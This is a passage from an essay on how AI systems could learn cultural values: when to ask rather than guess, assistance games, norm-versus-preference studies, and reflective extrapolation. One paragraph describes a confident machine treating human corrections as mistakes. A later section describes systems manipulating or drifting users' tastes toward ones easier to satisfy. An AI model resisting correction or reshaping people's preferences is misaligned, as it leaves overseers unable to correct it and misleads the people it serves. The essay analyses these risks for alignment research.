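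Strictly speaking, writing a letter is behaviour too, so the theorem still applies. A reader who takes the letter at face value has to assume that the woman is sincere and understands her own motives. But the training text also contains many judgments about when people are sincere, tempted or afraid. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree in these judgments, and infer that they share normative assumptions. A language model could learn those assumptions from text, although its developers would still have to decide whether to rely on them.

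Value learning would require care, because people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Much of the text about many societies also comes from visitors, who may explain a taboo quite differently from the people who follow it.

The Fijian women who avoid moray eel in pregnancy show why the explanation matters. If they care about the baby's health, a cheap test for the poison would let them eat the safe eels, but the test would be useless to them if they value the rule itself or keep it out of respect for their grandmothers. Their behaviour so far would be the same either way. Asking the women would quickly settle the question, but a model that had read only a missionary's remarks about superstition might well recommend the test to women who didn't want it.

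### When is it worth asking?

On the 90-society results, GPT-5 would correctly say which of two societies is more tolerant of a behaviour about 59 percent of the time. Suppose a wrong guess causes a loss *L*, a right guess causes none, and asking costs *c* but always gives the right answer. The average loss from guessing is

(1 − 0.59) × *L* = 0.41*L*

So asking pays whenever *c* is less than 41 percent of *L*.

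For example, a travel company wants to put a singing guide on its buses in either Peru or Poland, and would have to pay €10,000 in refunds if it chose the less tolerant country. Relying on the model's guess would cost it €4,100 on average (€900 less than tossing a coin), so a €2,000 survey is worth the money. If the refunds came to only €3,000, relying on the guess would cost €1,230 on average, and the survey would cost more than it saved.

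The most it is worth paying to ask about a preference, rather than guess, depends on the behaviour. For kissing, GPT-5 would guess right about 71 percent of the time, so asking is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 29 percent of the loss from a wrong guess. For talking, the limit is about 48 percent of that loss. A system that could tell which of its guesses are reliable would save money by asking only about the others.

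Asking doesn't always settle the matter, because people may give a polite answer instead of a true one. In Iran, good manners can require a guest to refuse food that they want. If the answer is wrong a tenth of the time, asking still leaves an average loss of 0.1*L*, so it is worthwhile only when the burden of asking is less than 31 percent of *L*. But a single answer may be reusable, and if the same decision comes up ten times, the burden is spread over all ten.

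The calculation also changes if one mistake is worse than the other. A system has less need to predict or ask when a cautious option does little harm. Suppose an assistant is writing a speech and estimates a 59 percent chance that the hosts won't mind a certain joke. Including the joke loses 10 points if they do mind, and leaving it out loses 1 point if they don't. The average loss is 4.1 points for including it and 0.59 for leaving it out. The assistant should leave the joke out, even though the hosts probably wouldn't mind, unless asking them would lose less than 0.59 points.

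Many useful questions take almost no effort to ask. For example, most of the tested models default to American norms when nobody names a country, so an assistant could improve its advice just by asking where the user is. Finding out what a whole society thinks takes much more work.

### Assistance games

The choice between guessing and asking is a simple case of an assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues introduced these games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine work together, and both succeed to the extent that they satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The person therefore has a reason to teach the machine, and the machine can do better by watching, asking and accepting correction.

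In *Machines learning values* (2020), the philosopher Steve Petersen discusses a related proposal from Nick Bostrom, in which a machine's goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope it can't read. The machine might assign a probability of 3 percent to one set of values, 17 percent to another, and so on, then choose the action with the highest expected value. It would probably avoid harming people while it is still learning, because harming them would conflict with most of the sets of values the envelope could plausibly contain. As the machine learns, its beliefs about its final goal improve, but the goal stays the same.

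Such a machine asks questions because it is uncertain, so its uncertainty has to be realistic. A language model's predictions could make it too confident. Suppose a model predicts the same rating for a behaviour in two countries. The countries may be known to agree, or the ratings could easily differ by a point in either direction. The machine has good reason to ask only in the second case. A single predicted number doesn't distinguish the two, and a machine that took small predicted differences as proof of small real ones would ask too rarely.

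The same thing can happen within a country. The fine-tuned model that predicted the same answer about wife-beating for every respondent would not show the machine that Kenyans disagree about it. Asking for probabilities helps, as it did with GPT-4o on that question.

Uncertainty also gives only temporary protection. Once the machine is confident about what people want, it expects to gain little from further questions or corrections. If it had misunderstood the people it was learning from, it would interpret attempts to correct it as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, because the machine needs a theory of human error to interpret the correction.

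### The norm or the person

Assistance games are easiest to describe with one person, because with a whole society somebody has to decide whose preferences count. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests what language models do when a personal preference conflicts with a local norm. In one scenario, guests at a dinner in India are expected to wait for the host, but one guest would like to start while the food is hot. The model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

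Mistral's small open model nearly always chose the norm, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. The Qwen and DeepSeek models also mostly followed norms, while Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the personal preference more often. Post-training moved the Llama model towards personal preferences and the Mistral model towards norms, so how a developer trains an assistant can influence whether it favors people who depart from a norm. The models allowed preferences about identity or health more often than preferences about convenience.

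The models also treated dissenters differently by country. They allowed personal preferences more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and followed norms more often in most of Asia and the Middle East. This may reflect real differences in how strictly people enforce norms. But a woman in Lahore who wants to break with custom would get less support from an assistant than a woman in Toronto, because of what other people in Lahore think.

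Borah and colleagues also asked people in five countries to judge such scenarios. People agreed least when judging situations in their own country, which suggests that local norms look more settled to outsiders. The models could often match the majority's choice but were poor at predicting how divided people were, with a best correlation of 0.24.

The forced choice leaves out what may be the best answer. In another scenario, a woman visiting a family in Afghanistan would prefer not to cover her hair when going out. An assistant could tell her what the family expects and what might happen if she doesn't cover it, then let her decide. An accurate prediction of a norm helps people who don't share it make this kind of decision, but it may harm them if the assistant treats the norm as an instruction.

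An average rating is a poor guide to decisions that affect everyone, such as whether a school canteen serves pork, because it can hide how much is at stake for each person. Ninety children who slightly prefer pork sausages may outweigh ten whose religion forbids them, unless the canteen offers a second dish. Averages can also include values that harm other people. If a third of the people in a country think a husband may beat his wife, it doesn't follow that an AI system should give their view a third of the weight.

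### What people would want on reflection

One way to avoid serving people's worst opinions is to ask what they would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. Yudkowsky made a proposal like this, called coherent extrapolated volition. Reflection would probably change some contingent preferences but not others. A Fijian woman who learned that freshwater eels are harmless might start eating them during pregnancy. An observant Jew who learned that pigs were expensive to keep in the ancient Near East would almost certainly keep avoiding pork, and no amount of information would make most foreigners enjoy salty liquorice.

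But people's reflections also depend on their history. Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes the proposal to use human behaviour to learn a complete utility function, which scores every possible outcome, and have an AI maximise it. To see whether this could work in principle, Shah allows the AI unlimited data, including simulations of people in any situation with invented memories. A commenter objected that people with different life experiences would have different values, so the simulations would not reveal one consistent set. Shah agreed that, if so, the search for the true human utility function is doomed.

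Culturally contingent preferences make this objection hard to avoid. A simulated Norwegian with memories of a childhood in Bangkok might love chili and care little about coats. Shah suggests starting from the people who exist now, with their real memories, and asking how they would respond to new experiences. That keeps the Norwegian's real upbringing, but the result could still depend on which experiences or arguments came first. Another commenter thought their own values would obviously be different if they had read Yudkowsky before the moral philosopher Peter Singer instead of after.

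Another suggestion from the discussion was to ask people how they want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then to learn only from lives of that kind. This gives people some control over the process, but what they ask for will also depend on their culture. Some would want years of open debate, and others would want to consult their elders.

### Changing the tastes it learns

A system that learns from people may also change them. Petersen warns that a machine able to revise its goals could drift towards ones that are easy to achieve, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are probably sour. He calls this "thinkful wishing". A recommendation system could get a similar result by shifting its users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

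If a system's predictions determine what people encounter, they may partly come true, even if that isn't the system's aim. People often come to like what they eat repeatedly, and in the artificial music market, false popularity counts made many songs genuinely popular.

Suppose the real difference between two countries in their liking for spicy food is 2 points on a 10-point scale, but a system predicts a difference of 1 and recommends recipes accordingly. Suppose also that each year the real difference moves a fifth of the way towards the predicted one. After *t* years it will be

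1 + 0.8^*t*

This is 1.8 after one year and about 1.1 after ten. The system's error has almost disappeared and the countries have become more alike, although the system has learned nothing. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strongly recommendations from language models affect tastes in food. But the example shows that an improvement in accuracy does not prove that a system has learned what people like.

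To detect such changes, researchers would need to record people's preferences before they start using the system, and compare them over time with people who don't use it. They would also have to decide which changes are harmful. A Norwegian who learns to love chili because an assistant suggested a Thai recipe has probably lost nothing. One possible standard comes from Armstrong and Mindermann, who suggest that a system manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own preferences. But to apply it, researchers would first have to know which preferences are people's own, and the system may already have changed those.
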